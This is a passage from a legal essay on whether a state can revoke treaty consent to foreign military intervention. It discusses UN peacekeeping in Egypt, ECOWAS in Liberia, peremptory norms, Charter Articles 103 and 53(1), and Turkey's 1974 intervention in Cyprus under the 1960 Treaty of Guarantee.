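A dispute over peacekeepers comes closer to the question of a promise not to withdraw consent. The United Nations Emergency Force deployed in Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956. In a 1957 memorandum, which Wippman cites, UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld recorded his understanding that Egypt had limited its right to revoke consent. On that understanding, the force could stay until it had completed its mission, and Egypt and the United Nations would decide together when that was. In May 1967, weeks before war broke out between Egypt and Israel, Egypt told the force to leave anyway. Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, studied the legal position and concluded that the United Nations had to withdraw.

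Critics said that Egypt had been legally obliged to let the force finish its work. They also warned that a government could accept peacekeepers to gain time and dismiss them once ready to fight. Wippman takes this danger seriously, but he thinks that keeping troops in a state without its present consent restricts its autonomy so directly that the state must retain the final right to remove them. As a compromise, he would require reasonable notice so that everyone can prepare for the departure.

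U Thant's decision to withdraw the United Nations force from Egypt supports the revocation rule better than the Congo judgment does, because the force left despite evidence that Egypt had promised to let it stay. But Hammarskjöld's memorandum recorded only his own understanding of the deal, and the UN's decision to leave does not prove that every other force must leave when the host state objects. In addition, the force was there to keep the peace between Egypt and Israel, and had no mandate to protect Egyptians from their own government.

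Wippman's notice requirement would not help the republic's villagers either. It is meant to manage troops' departure, and on 4 June the other members' troops have not yet arrived. It would matter if the president had let them in and then changed his mind in July.

### Who can object for the state

If an objection always prevails, it matters a great deal who can make it. Wippman starts from the idea that intervention is wrongful when it goes against the will of the state. Other states normally treat the government that controls the country as expressing that will. He defends this test of control as a rough substitute for asking whether the government really represents the political community, and one that outsiders can apply fairly objectively. Under this test, the republic's president speaks for the state while he controls the capital and most of the territory, however he treats the northern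 province, and the villagers cannot override him by asking for foreign troops.

The test works badly when armed communities have divided a state between them. Suppose that a northern and a southern authority each control half of a state, that both accept a foreign force, and that the southern authority later tells it to leave. Wippman sees two possible analyses. If the force always needs the present consent of the whole state, the southern objection ends its permission. But if withdrawing consent also requires the whole state, the force may stay until the north objects too. He does not set a general rule, and would give the United Nations and regional organisations some leeway to decide whether one side's objection ends the permission.

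West African states faced this problem in Liberia. When ECOWAS sent troops there in August 1990, President Samuel Doe and the leader of a smaller rebel group welcomed them, but Charles Taylor, who led the strongest rebel force, did not. According to Wippman, the factions gave and withdrew consent over the next six years, while ECOWAS acted as if it always had full consent, with the apparent approval of the United Nations. A peace agreement of July 1993 authorised the ECOWAS force to use its "peace-enforcement powers" against anyone who violated the agreement. The parties thus came close to consenting in advance to force against themselves, but Wippman thought it too soon to tell whether such terms would be useful. In Somalia and the former Yugoslavia, where consent also broke down, the Security Council avoided the problem by switching to its own enforcement powers.

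The United Nations relies on the consent of the recognised government alone to keep peacekeepers in Cyprus, and the Security Council resolutions cite that consent. Greek Cypriots dominate the government, although Turkish Cypriots have long controlled more than a third of the island. Wippman explains the UN's reliance partly by the government's control of most of Cyprus. He adds that the government would control the whole island if Turkey had not intervened militarily. A community that holds territory only with the help of a foreign army therefore does not automatically gain a say in whether the state consents.

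Nolte suggests a stricter approach to invitations by some divided states. If a transitional government consists of all the important parties to a conflict, he thinks it generally cannot invite foreign troops unless its main political forces agree. Requiring the same agreement for an objection would have the opposite effect, because foreign troops already in the country could stay until the main parties agreed to object. A lawyer who starts from the principle of non-intervention should probably let any main party block an invitation or withdraw consent. The drawback is that a majority could then cancel, on its own, a permission that the state had given mainly to protect a minority.

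A Just Security article reports a suggestion that a government may also forfeit its right to revoke consent in extreme cases, if it violates its responsibility to protect its people. The reasoning is that this right comes from sovereignty, which the responsibility to protect limits. The article regards this as legally much harder to establish than a limit on coup leaders, and does not take a final position on either.

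Nolte's work offers some indirect support. He thinks that a government committing genocide cannot invite foreign troops, because of its people's right to self-determination. If the same test applies to revoking consent, as Just Security holds, such a government could not cancel the treaty permission either, though neither source draws that conclusion. The result for the republic would then depend on whether the killings amounted to genocide, and the president would no doubt claim that his army was fighting insurgents.

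This exception would not give outsiders a general right to intervene. A government does not consent to intervention by losing the power to refuse it, so the members would still need the permission given in 2000. The clause would then matter a good deal, and the revocation rule would come much closer to the position of Hathaway and colleagues.

### Breaking the treaty without licensing force

If the republic's treaty stated expressly that consent lasts until denunciation takes effect, the president's refusal would look like a clear breach. Hafner argues that even if the objection breaches the treaty, the other members still may not use force.

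The members could demand compensation for the broken treaty, or sue if some court had jurisdiction. They could also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts used to press a wrongdoer into compliance, such as suspending trade privileges they owe the republic under another treaty. But under Article 50 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, countermeasures may not affect the obligation to refrain from force. The members can therefore treat the republic as a treaty-breaker, but they gain no right to cross its border. Similarly, a patient who signs a contract for an operation and refuses on the day may owe the surgeon a fee, but the surgeon may not operate. The Kiel Canal case also fits the argument, since it ended in compensation, not forced passage.

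Hafner's account is a good answer to the complaint that the revocation rule abolishes the duty to keep treaties, because under it the duty survives and breaking it has consequences. Article 5 of the Rhodes Resolution may leave the treaty with less value than Hafner's account does, because a state that is "free" to withdraw its consent despite a treaty arguably commits no breach. The other members would then have no claim to compensation.

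But Hafner's argument does not refute Hathaway and colleagues, who think that the permission of 2000 is still valid. On their view, the operation is not prohibited force, so it needs no justification as a countermeasure and Article 50 is irrelevant. Hafner disagrees with them at an earlier step, where he asserts that military measures over a state's objection are an act of force against it whether or not it was legally entitled to object. Since that is the point in dispute, he assumes what he needs to prove.

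Hafner's reasons for this view are thin. He says that practice and legal writing "seem to accept" a right to revoke, because foreign interference affects the territorial sovereignty that is central to a state's identity. Most members of the Institute's committee who answered his questionnaire also favoured withdrawal at any time, although one, Budislav Vukas, linked it to the emergence of a new situation. Hafner relies mainly on Wippman for the legal writing, and says that Wippman strongly favours such a right. Yet in 1996 Wippman saw "considerable uncertainty" about whether states can authorise intervention by treaty without consenting again at the time of the intervention.

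A better defence of Hafner's step would begin with the purpose of the ban on force, which is to stop states from fighting one another. If the president orders his army to resist, soldiers of different states will be killing each other on 5 June, whatever the republic signed in 2000. Whether the law on the conduct of war applies would depend on the same facts. Hafner cites the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that an international armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. A battle at the republic's border would probably meet that description even if the clause were valid.

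This makes the president's position more plausible but does not prove it. The laws of war protect soldiers and civilians on both sides regardless of which side may lawfully fight, so applying them cannot establish that the members acted illegally. An operation that the Security Council authorises may lead to the same battle, over the same objection, and still be lawful, so the fighting alone cannot make the operation illegal. Hafner also needs to explain why a regional treaty cannot give the kind of lasting permission that every state gave when it joined the United Nations.

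## The view that such clauses are void or need Security Council approval

Lawyers who take this view think the other members had no usable permission to intervene, even before the president objected. They argue that a group of states cannot use a regional treaty to give themselves a power like the Security Council's. Some argue that the clause conflicts with peremptory norms, which would make it void. Others rely on the UN Charter, under which the clause could be valid but the members could not act on it without the Council's approval.

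### The argument from peremptory norms

The argument that the republic's clause is void has four steps:

1. The ban on force in Article 2(4) of the Charter is a peremptory norm, so states cannot set it aside by agreement.
2. The clause permits the other members to use force on the republic's territory against its will.
3. Force against a state's will is exactly what the ban prohibits, so the clause is an agreement to set the ban aside.
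4. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm when the states concluded it.

Cyprus has made a claim of this kind about Article IV of its 1960 treaty with the guarantor powers.

Taken strictly, the argument would void the whole founding treaty of the African Union, which is more than the president needs. Under Article 44 of the Convention, when a treaty is void on this ground, states cannot remove the offending clause and keep the rest. The International Law Commission repeated that rule in 2022 in its conclusions on peremptory norms. Hafner takes the milder view that provisions for military intervention are void only so far as they conflict with peremptory norms, and he accepts some specific clauses.

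The first step is open to some doubt. Many lawyers treat the whole ban on force as peremptory, but the Commission's 2022 list of examples names only the prohibition of aggression. Defenders of the clause can therefore argue that a treaty is void only if it permits aggression, although the list is not exhaustive and so does not prove that states may contract out of the rest of the ban. They would still have to explain why sending an army across a border over the government's protest is not aggression. A humanitarian motive would not be enough, because the 1974 Definition of Aggression includes invasion and rules out any political or military justification for it.

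A clause might also conflict with the right of peoples to self-determination, another peremptory norm on the Commission's list. Hafner reasons that this right belongs to the people, so their government cannot give it away by consenting to foreign troops. A treaty that let a neighbour keep a ruling family in power against a popular revolt would be hard to defend on this ground. Peters mentions a related principle, that a state cannot pass on an authority it does not have, such as an authority to commit war crimes. Neither point weakens the republic's clause much, because the republic could lawfully use force to stop its own soldiers from killing villagers, and that is the task it gave to the other members.

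### Whether consent keeps the operation outside the ban

The usual reply is to dispute the third step. If the absence of consent is part of what makes force unlawful, the ban never applies to force a state has consented to, so the state has not set the ban aside by consenting. Gregory Fox (2023) points out in *Invitations to Intervene after the Cold War* that this reading avoids any clash with a peremptory norm, and adds that a broad peremptory bar on invited intervention is not widely accepted.

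The reply is convincing when a government wants the troops, as Mali's did in 2013, but less convincing on 5 June 2018, when the president has told his army to resist. Karine Bannelier and Théodore Christakis say that invited force falls outside Article 2(4) because the two states are cooperating. Olivier Corten similarly writes that consent moves a situation from the domain of force to that of friendly relations. A battle at the republic's border is neither cooperation nor friendly relations, whatever the republic signed in 2000.

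Defenders of the clause therefore need another explanation. They can say that a state's will is the will it expressed by treaty, so the operation goes against the government's wishes but not the state's will. If so, the second step is wrong and there is no conflict. If only the state's present wishes count, the operation is unlawful once the president objects. The answer depends on whether consent given in 2000 still counts. The ban's peremptory status does not settle that, because it prevents states from waiving the ban, while the dispute is about what the ban covers.

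Even if the state's present wishes are decisive, the clause need not be void. The members could still use it when the state does not object, and only a promise that the permission will outlast an objection would conflict with the ban. The Commission's 2022 conclusions recommend interpreting other rules, as far as possible, consistently with peremptory norms. A judge who followed that recommendation could read into the republic's clause an implied condition that it operates only until the state objects, and the rest of the treaty would survive. The president would then win because he objected, as he would under the revocation rule, and the argument from peremptory norms would add very little.

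### How general a permission can be

A more careful version of the argument depends on how general the permission is. In *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent*, Butchard quotes three lawyers who draw the line between valid and invalid consent in different places. James Crawford, who guided the Commission's work on state responsibility, wrote in 1999 that the ban on force contains an "intrinsic" element of consent. But he distinguished consent that applies Article 2(4) from consent that "displaces or excludes it entirely", which he considered invalid. A treaty allowing a neighbour to send in its army whenever it liked would presumably be of the invalid kind. Crawford did not explain how much narrower a permission must be to be valid.

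In 2006, Giorgio Gaja, who led the Commission's work on international organisations, thought a state could validly consent to a specific intervention, but that a general consent allowing another state to intervene "on its own initiative" would conflict with the peremptory norm. The republic's clause falls between these cases. It is broader than consent to a specific operation, since nobody in 2000 knew where or when troops would be needed. But it does not let one state intervene whenever it chooses, because it requires that civilians be dying in large numbers and that the members decide together.

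Corten distinguishes cases by what the troops will do. He accepts that a treaty is enough to station foreign troops in a country or let them pass through, and he would even require the state to follow treaty procedures to withdraw that permission. For a genuine use of force, he finds it hard to see how ad hoc consent could be avoided. The republic's clause fails this test because the force would be sent to fight. Corten's distinction is attractive because a garrison threatens much less than an invasion. But his reason is that only ad hoc consent can take an operation outside the definition of force, which nearly restates his conclusion.

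Butchard challenges Gaja and Corten with the example of the Security Council, to which UN members also gave a very general permission by treaty. If general permissions violate a peremptory norm, that one should too. Gaja says the Council's power clearly involves no breach, and Corten says this "goes without saying". Butchard finds neither answer adequate, and he is right that anyone who condemns regional clauses for being general must explain why the Charter is different.

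### Consent as part of the definition, or as a defence

Butchard's own explanation depends on the wording of Article 2(4), which prohibits force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and also force "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". He thinks a state can narrow the protection of its territory and independence by consenting, because these derive from its sovereignty. In his view, it cannot consent to force that is inconsistent with the UN's purposes, because those purposes do not belong to any one state. So he treats consent as part of the definition of prohibited force, but only where the definition concerns territorial integrity or political independence.

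He argues that unilateral force is always inconsistent with those purposes. His main evidence is the 1945 report of the committee that drafted the article, which recorded that unilateral force "is not authorized or admitted". He defines unilateral force as force that a state or coalition starts outside the UN system without the target state's "ad hoc or 'informed' consent". A general and imprecise permission to intervene at any time is not consent of that kind, because the target state has no say in the operation. The Council's operations are not unilateral, so his reading explains why states could give the Council a permission they cannot give a neighbour.

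The republic's members could answer that their clause is precise, that the republic knew what it was signing and that a joint decision is hardly unilateral. Butchard's definition covers coalitions, so the vote alone does not help them, but the phrase "informed consent" may allow a narrowly drafted clause. The historical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The committee was reassuring Norway that the Charter would not allow states to use force on their own authority, and its report does not deal with a state that had agreed to the force beforehand. Butchard accepts that the meaning of "unilateral" needs more research.

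Paddeu (2020), in *Military Assistance on Request and General Reasons Against Force*, argues that the ban on force covers all force between states and that consent is a defence rather than part of the ban's definition, much as a surgeon's cut is an injury that the patient's agreement justifies. If the ban covered only force without consent, she argues, force with consent would need no justification, as though it harmed nobody, yet any use of force harms or threatens international peace. She also observes that states offer justifications for force, and expect them from others, even when the territorial state has agreed.

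The choice affects who has to prove what. If consent is part of the definition, an accuser must show that the republic did not consent, which the treaty of 2000 makes difficult. If consent is a defence, the members commit a prima facie breach by crossing the border, and they must show that a treaty signed eighteen years earlier justifies it. Any doubt about the clause's scope, or about whether the killing amounts to the event stated in the clause, then counts against them.

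Treating consent as a defence does not automatically exclude advance consent. Article 20 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility refers to consent to a "given act", which suggests a specific act, but the Commission's commentary accepts that a state may consent in advance. Paddeu's reasoning still makes the president's objection more important. Foreign troops whom a government welcomes may threaten peace only slightly, but if they have to fight the national army to enter, the harm that needs justifying is much greater.

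The defence account also has a serious problem. Under Article 26 of the same articles, none of the Commission's general defences, including consent, can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. If the whole ban on force is peremptory, the defence fails even for an ordinary invitation. To avoid this, supporters must either narrow the peremptory rule, perhaps to aggression, or argue that the law on force has its own defence of consent, to which Article 26 does not apply.

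The Commission's commentary on Article 26 partly supports both sides. It wrote that no state can release another from a peremptory norm "whether by treaty or otherwise", and gave genocide and torture as examples. It added that consent may matter in applying some of these norms, and that a state can validly agree to host a "foreign military presence" for a lawful purpose. Genocide and torture wrong people whose protection the state has no right to bargain away, whereas a state may open its border to whomever it likes. It is therefore implausible that consent never matters to the ban on force. But the Commission's example was a military presence, and it did not say whether consent would still be valid if the government objected when the troops arrived. It also left other parts of international law to determine when consent is valid.

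The main UN texts do not resolve the matter. Dino Kritsiotis notes that the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states does not mention consent where it elaborates on the bans on force and intervention. Kritsiotis suggests that the drafters may have thought it too obvious to state. If so, they were probably thinking of a government that wants help, and the declaration is poor evidence about one that refuses it.

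### Article 103 and the priority of Charter duties

Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a member's Charter duties priority over conflicting duties under any other treaty. Unlike the rule on peremptory norms, Article 103 does not make the other treaty void. If the republic's treaty also set up a customs union and a regional court, both would continue. The members could still rely on the intervention clause unless using it would breach the Charter. If the Security Council authorised the operation on 4 June, the conflict would disappear and the members could use the clause's voting rules and command arrangements.

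Hafner considers it undisputed that intervention clauses are illicit under Article 103 to the extent that they allow clear violations of Article 2(4). That may well be undisputed, but only because it leaves open whether advance consent keeps an intervention outside Article 2(4). If the consent of 2000 does so, the members have no Charter duty to stay out, and there is no Charter obligation for Article 103 to prioritize. The General Assembly's 1987 declaration on the use of force, which Hafner quotes, leaves the same question open. It rules out any justification for force "in violation of the Charter", but the dispute is about whether this force violates the Charter.

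Hafner also describes a broader argument, that a government's request for troops amounts to an agreement with the state that sends them, so Article 103 would override the request too. This would make most invited interventions unlawful, a conclusion almost no lawyer accepts.

The article also fits intervention clauses poorly because it deals with conflicting obligations, and the republic's treaty allows the other members to intervene but does not oblige them to. They can obey both treaties by not intervening, so on a literal reading there is no conflict. A court might well reject that reading, since it would be strange if states could escape the Charter by writing "may" instead of "shall". Even so, Article 103 decides little by itself. It mainly serves to limit the consequences once another argument has shown that the operation breaks the Charter.

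### Article 53(1) and regional enforcement

Article 53(1) of the Charter, which is unrelated to Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, allows the Security Council to use regional organisations for enforcement action under its authority, but provides that they may take "no enforcement action" without its authorisation. On this argument, the republic's treaty is valid, and the members' mistake, if they made one, was to send troops without the Council's authorisation.

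Whether an operation with advance consent needs Security Council approval depends on whether it is enforcement action, a term the Charter does not define. Governments have sometimes read the term narrowly to suit themselves. When the Organization of American States recommended a naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, American government lawyers argued that the quarantine was not enforcement action, because members were free to ignore a recommendation.

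Defenders of intervention clauses argue that enforcement means coercing a state, and that a state that has agreed to an operation is not coerced. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in its 1962 advisory opinion on the costs of UN operations. It found that the UN force in Egypt was not an enforcement measure, partly because the United Nations was to set it up with the consent of the countries concerned. But Egypt had agreed to that particular force at the time, not just to a general clause years earlier.

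The Charter also gives a strong reason to think that advance consent is not enough without Security Council approval. Every UN member agreed in advance to the Council's powers, yet the Charter still calls the Council's coercive measures enforcement. Consent by treaty therefore does not stop an action from being enforcement when the state resists it. It is hard to argue that the word means something different for a regional organisation acting under its own treaty, because Article 53(1) uses it in consecutive sentences, first for what regional organisations do on the Council's behalf and then for what they may not do without the Council's authorisation.

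Even if treaty consent were enough, Article 53(1) would still protect most states that join a regional organisation, because they do not agree to armed intervention by joining. Only states that had accepted an express clause would lose that protection. Some opponents of the clauses therefore go too far when they argue that Article 53(1) would hardly ever apply to an organisation's own members, on the ground that all of them have signed its treaty.

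The objection probably matters more under Article 53(1) than in the argument from peremptory norms. If the president had asked for the troops on 4 June, they would be helping his government, and the operation would not be enforcement against the republic. If he stayed silent, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it was. Once he refuses and orders his army to fight, it takes a strained reading to say that the members are not enforcing anything. Article 53(1) therefore gives him a better argument than the claim that the treaty was void from the start.

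The Security Council's practice does not settle whether an intervention based on consent also needs its approval. Corten reports that in the 1990s the Council tended to authorise operations even where the official authorities had agreed, as in Somalia, Haiti and Albania. This may show that governments thought consent was insufficient, or only that they wanted more political support. He finds that more recently the Council has not necessarily authorised such operations, but has passed judgment on who may consent and for what purpose. African organisations have at times intervened without the Council's approval.

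A duty to seek the Council's approval is less impractical than it was during the Cold War. In the data Fox presents, the Council issued a resolution or a presidential statement on 82 per cent of consensual interventions since 1990. But a statement is much easier to get than an authorisation to use force, which needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. The African clauses would be of little use if the members had to wait for an authorisation that one of the president's allies could veto. This is a practical reason for reading Article 53(1) narrowly, but every African member accepted the veto when it joined the United Nations.

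Article 53(1) applies to regional arrangements and agencies, so a neighbour with a similar right to intervene under an ordinary two-state treaty could argue that it needs no approval. This is odd, because a single neighbour is the more dangerous intervener, as no other state has a vote on what it does. Lawyers seeking to restrain it would have to rely on the ban on force itself, and so on the argument about consent.

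### When there was never a permission to revoke

Suppose the president says nothing on 4 June, the troops cross the border on 5 June and he tells them to leave on 20 June. Under the revocation rule, their first fifteen days in the republic were lawful. If the clause was void, or if the troops needed the Council's approval and did not have it, the operation was unlawful from the start, and the republic could claim compensation for damage done before he spoke. His objection on 20 June is not needed to make the operation unlawful, though it may be useful evidence that he had not quietly invited the troops.

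The members might argue that they relied on the treaty in good faith. Article 69 of the Vienna Convention protects some acts that states performed in good faith before anyone claimed that the treaty was invalid, and Peters draws on it to suggest a similar approach when an invitation turns out to be invalid. Article 71 is stricter for treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm. The parties must undo, as far as possible, the consequences of anything they did in reliance on the conflicting provision. The members would at least have to withdraw their troops.

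A later government of the republic could not fully remedy the breach by accepting what the members had done. Butchard notes, citing the Commission's commentary, that a breach of a peremptory norm concerns all states, so the injured state's acceptance does not remove the others' interest in a proper settlement. If the only fault was a failure to obtain the Council's approval, however, the treaty would remain in force and the members could still ask the Council to authorise the rest of the operation.

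If the president had instead asked for the troops on 4 June, the members could have relied on his request and ignored the clause. On this view, his agreement can make the operation lawful, although his refusal is not what makes it unlawful.

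## Cyprus in 1974: whether other states accepted a treaty right to intervene

On 20 July 1974 Turkey landed troops in Cyprus, relying on a treaty Cyprus had signed in 1960. The recognised Cypriot government objected the same day, and the UN Security Council met within hours, so other governments faced much the same situation as in the invented republic. The main difference is that the republic's clause plainly allows troops, whereas the parties to the Cypriot treaty have never agreed whether theirs does. Other states could therefore reject Turkey's claim without deciding whether a clearer permission would still have bound Cyprus after it objected.

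### The settlement of 1960

Cyprus was a British colony until 1960. Greek Cypriots made up about four fifths of the population, and most of them wanted union with Greece, while many Turkish Cypriots wanted to partition the island. Independence was a compromise, and the Greek and Turkish governments worked out its main terms at Zurich between 5 and 11 February 1959. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Facts*, part of a legal opinion by the British lawyer Maurice Mendelson, records that the two prime ministers initialled an outline of the new state's constitution at Zurich. Archbishop Makarios then attended a conference in London for the Greek Cypriots, and Fazıl Küçük attended for the Turkish Cypriots.

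The constitution gave Cyprus a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each with a veto over foreign affairs, defence and security. A Treaty of Alliance stationed small Greek and Turkish contingents on the island. In the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), Cyprus promised to maintain its independence and respect its constitution, and not to unite with any other state or allow partition. Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed Cyprus's independence, territory and the constitution's basic articles. The president, Makarios, and the vice-president, Küçük, both signed the treaty for Cyprus on 16 August 1960, the day it became independent.

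### What Article IV requires

Article IV, the intervention clause, applies if the treaty is breached. Cyprus could breach it by abandoning its constitution, or Greece by promoting union with Cyprus. The treaty doesn't name anyone to decide whether a breach has occurred, so each guarantor power has to judge for itself.

After a breach, the three guarantor powers must consult each other about the "representations or measures" needed to restore compliance, but they do not have to consult Cyprus. The drafters expected them to settle their response without the Cypriot government, which counts against reading the clause as requiring a fresh request from that government.

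Under Article IV, each guarantor power "reserves the right to take action" alone where "common or concerted action may not prove possible". The article does not specify how long the three powers must try to agree, or whether one refusal is enough. A power acting alone must have the "sole aim" of restoring the arrangements that the treaty set up, so it could not use Article IV to improve on the 1960 settlement, even if it had good reason to think the settlement had failed.

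The Treaty of Guarantee does not say how long it lasts or how a party might leave. Its last article covers only entry into force and registration with the United Nations. Under the presumption against unilateral withdrawal that the Vienna Convention later adopted, Cyprus probably could not have denounced the treaty alone. The constitution made withdrawal harder still by giving the treaty constitutional force in an article that could not be amended. If Article IV permitted force, Cyprus had consented to it indefinitely from the day it became a state.

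### Whether "action" includes force

Greek and Greek Cypriot lawyers read "action" as covering only peaceful steps, such as protests and economic pressure, while Turkey reads it as including an invasion. The wording does not settle the dispute. Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, points out that even "measures" is ambiguous, since the UN Charter uses the word for both peaceful sanctions and steps that involve force.

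Turkey's best textual argument is that a guarantee would be worth little if it allowed only protest, which any state can make without a treaty. But the clause would still have some effect if it allowed only peaceful measures. Economic pressure on a country to change its constitution could breach the ban on intervention, so the guarantor powers had reason to obtain permission for it. The word "reserves" also slightly supports Cyprus's case, because a state normally reserves a right it already has, and by 1960 no state had a general right to invade another to restore its constitution.

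No official record of the Zurich talks exists. Kareklas relies on an account by the historian Stephen Xydis, who interviewed Greek participants. Turkey submitted a draft that would have let a guarantor power act alone without first establishing that joint action was impossible. The Turkish negotiators also asked for an express reference to "military" action. The Greek negotiators objected that the Charter prohibited such action without a Security Council decision, and perhaps even with one. The word does not appear in the final text. Xydis concluded that the Turks, but not the Greeks, still had force in mind as a last resort.

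This account comes from one side, but if it is right, Greece and Turkey chose an ambiguous word because they could not agree on what it should mean. That seriously weakens the argument that Article IV was consent to an invasion, since consent covers only what a state has agreed to. Cyprus's agreement is what matters, and Cyprus was not yet a state when Greece and Turkey chose the wording. A lawyer who reads standing rights over foreign territory narrowly, as Schücking did in the Kiel Canal case, would resolve the doubt in Cyprus's favour. Turkey could reply that Makarios had months to study the text and must have known how Turkey was likely to use it.

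British opinion was divided. Elihu Lauterpacht, an international lawyer whom the Cypriot government consulted in London on 25 January 1964, advised that the treaty was valid but gave no right of armed intervention. In 1976, however, when members of a House of Commons committee asked the Foreign Secretary, James Callaghan, whether Britain had been entitled to use force in 1974, he answered, "I dare say legally we had". The committee concluded that Britain had a legal right to intervene, a moral obligation to do so and the military capacity, and that the government refused to explain why it had not. Callaghan's remark was hardly a considered legal position, and the committee did not speak for the government, but their views show that Turkey was not alone in thinking that "action" in the treaty might include force.

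### Cyprus's objections before 1974

Cyprus had objected to the clause for a decade before Turkey used it. In November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen changes to the constitution, some to articles that the constitution made unamendable. Turkey rejected them, and fighting between the two communities broke out on 21 December. Five days later Cyprus complained to the Security Council that Turkey was threatening and using force against it. The letter was still on the agenda at the UN Security Council's *1097th Meeting* (1964) the following February. But in the same week as the complaint, the government accepted the guarantor powers' offer of a joint truce force under British command, thus consenting ad hoc to a joint operation while objecting to Turkey acting alone.

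On 1 January 1964 Makarios announced that Cyprus was ending the treaties of guarantee and alliance, which looked like denunciation. After Britain protested, he turned this into a proposal to negotiate by stating that the government wished to end the treaties by appropriate means. In April he went further and declared the Treaty of Alliance at an end because the Turkish contingent had left its camp and refused to return. Turkey rejected this and kept the contingent on the island.

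In Security Council debates in 1964 and 1965, the Cypriot foreign minister, Spyros Kyprianou, called the 1960 agreements unequal treaties and therefore null and void. Kareklas quotes him as saying that the constitution had been "foisted on Cyprus" and that together with the guarantee it put the republic in a "strait jacket". The Cypriot government also told the Council that Greece had disclaimed any right of military intervention. But according to Kareklas, Cypriot representatives never took the unequal-treaties argument to its logical conclusion, that the whole settlement was void. Doing so would have cast doubt on the constitution that gave their government its authority.

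In February 1964, states also disagreed about who could speak for Cyprus. Turkey asked the UN Security Council to hear Rauf Denktaş, a Turkish Cypriot leader, as the representative of his community. The Soviet delegate replied that Cyprus had only one party in the debate, its government. According to the Council's record, the British delegate answered that the constitution recognised a separate Turkish Cypriot community and gave the vice-president rights over foreign affairs and defence. The Council heard Denktaş under a rule that lets it invite anyone with useful information, so it did not decide whether his community had any share in the state's power to consent or object.

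The UN's decisions of those years also left Article IV unsettled. In resolution 186 of March 1964, which created the peacekeeping force in Cyprus, the Security Council cited the Charter's ban on force. It mentioned the 1960 treaties only to say that it had considered the parties' positions on them, and it did not explain how the treaties fitted with the ban. In December 1965 the General Assembly declared that Cyprus was entitled to full independence without foreign intervention. Cyprus could fairly read this as support for its position, but only 47 states voted for the resolution, with 5 against and 54 abstaining.

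### Whether the treaty was still in force

In the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Law*, another part of the same opinion, Mendelson answers Cyprus's attacks on the treaty. He wrote the opinion to show that the 1960 agreements barred Cyprus from joining the European Union, so he focused on the promise not to unite with other states. He defends the treaty's validity there but does not argue that the 1974 landing was lawful.

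His reply to the complaint of coercion is fairly strong. Greek Cypriot representatives attended the London conference, took part in fifteen months of drafting and obtained small changes to the guarantee. Makarios disliked the outcome, but nobody had threatened him personally or threatened the republic with force. A weak bargaining position does not make a treaty void under the Vienna Convention, and if it did, many peace settlements would be void too.

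Mendelson also observes that, as far as he knew, no party had formally sought to terminate the treaty or withdraw from it. Makarios's announcement of January 1964 is weak evidence to the contrary, because a softer statement followed it. Cyprus itself later relied on the Treaty of Guarantee, arguing in its case against Turkey before the European Commission of Human Rights that the intervention had violated it. Greece emphasised its special position as a guarantor power, and a British minister confirmed in 1987 that the treaty still applied. Britain had its own interest in preserving the settlement, because its military bases on the island depend on the same group of agreements.

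Mendelson answers the general argument that the clause conflicts with a peremptory norm by saying that lawyers still contested the existence of such norms in 1960 and that the Vienna Convention is not retroactive. He adds that if a later norm invalidated Article IV, the rest of the treaty might well survive. This protects the promises he was interested in but does little to support Turkey's right to intervene. The Charter's ban on force was already fifteen years old when the parties signed, and Article 103 gave Charter duties priority whether or not anyone called them peremptory.

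A more unusual defence of the treaty right rests on the agreement between Cyprus's two communities. Kareklas cites the Italian lawyer Natalino Ronzitti, who discussed a suggestion by the German lawyer Wilhelm Wengler. Wengler thought that a treaty permitting intervention against a future government's will was generally void, but might be valid if it protected an agreement between different peoples to live together in one state. Ronzitti thought this exception fitted Cyprus perfectly. On this reasoning, the Turkish Cypriots had accepted a common state partly because outsiders guaranteed their place in it, so a Greek Cypriot government could not cancel the guarantee alone. The guarantee therefore has a definite beneficiary, unlike most intervention clauses. The argument explains why the permission might remain valid after a government objects, but not why a state with its own ambitions in Cyprus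 should be the one to enforce it.

### The coup and the two offensives

By 1974 a military government ruled Greece, and Greek officers commanded the Cypriot National Guard. Makarios believed these officers were working with EOKA-B, an armed group that wanted union with Greece, and on 2 July he asked the Greek president to recall them. On 15 July the National Guard attacked the presidential palace and installed Nikos Sampson, whom Makarios described as a well-known gunman, as president. Makarios escaped to Paphos. A British helicopter took him from there to one of Britain's bases, and he went on to London and New York.

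The Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London on 17 July to propose joint action under the treaty. Britain would not use force, and Ecevit made clear that Turkey might intervene alone. On 19 July Makarios addressed the Security Council. At 4.50 the next morning, the Turkish ambassador in Nicosia telephoned the commander of the UN peacekeepers to say that troops would arrive very soon. Paratroopers began landing shortly after six, and other troops came ashore near Kyrenia on the northern coast.

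A ceasefire paused the fighting on 22 July. The next day Sampson resigned, and Glafkos Clerides, the president of the House of Representatives, became acting president under the constitution. The Greek military government was collapsing at the same time. The three guarantor powers met in Geneva and on 30 July issued a joint declaration meant to stabilise the ceasefire.

A second round of talks, which included both communities, broke down in the early hours of 14 August. Clerides had asked for a short adjournment to consult in Nicosia about Turkish demands for separate zones. Turkey refused and began its second offensive that morning. When it ended on 16 August, Turkish forces held about 36 per cent of the island. More than 150,000 Greek Cypriots eventually lost their homes in the north.

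### Who could object for Cyprus

After the coup, both Makarios and the new regime claimed to speak for Cyprus. On 17 July Dimitriou, the regime's foreign minister, sent a telegram dismissing Cyprus's ambassador to the United Nations, Zenon Rossides. A second telegram named a replacement and asked for the debate to be delayed by 24 hours. According to the UN Security Council's *Seventeen Hundred and Eightieth Meeting* (1974), the members agreed to receive Makarios as president and to treat Rossides as Cyprus's representative, because the head of state had accredited him. They did so even though Sampson controlled the capital, so they did not apply the test of control that Wippman describes. It probably mattered that the coup was a foreign operation and only four days old.

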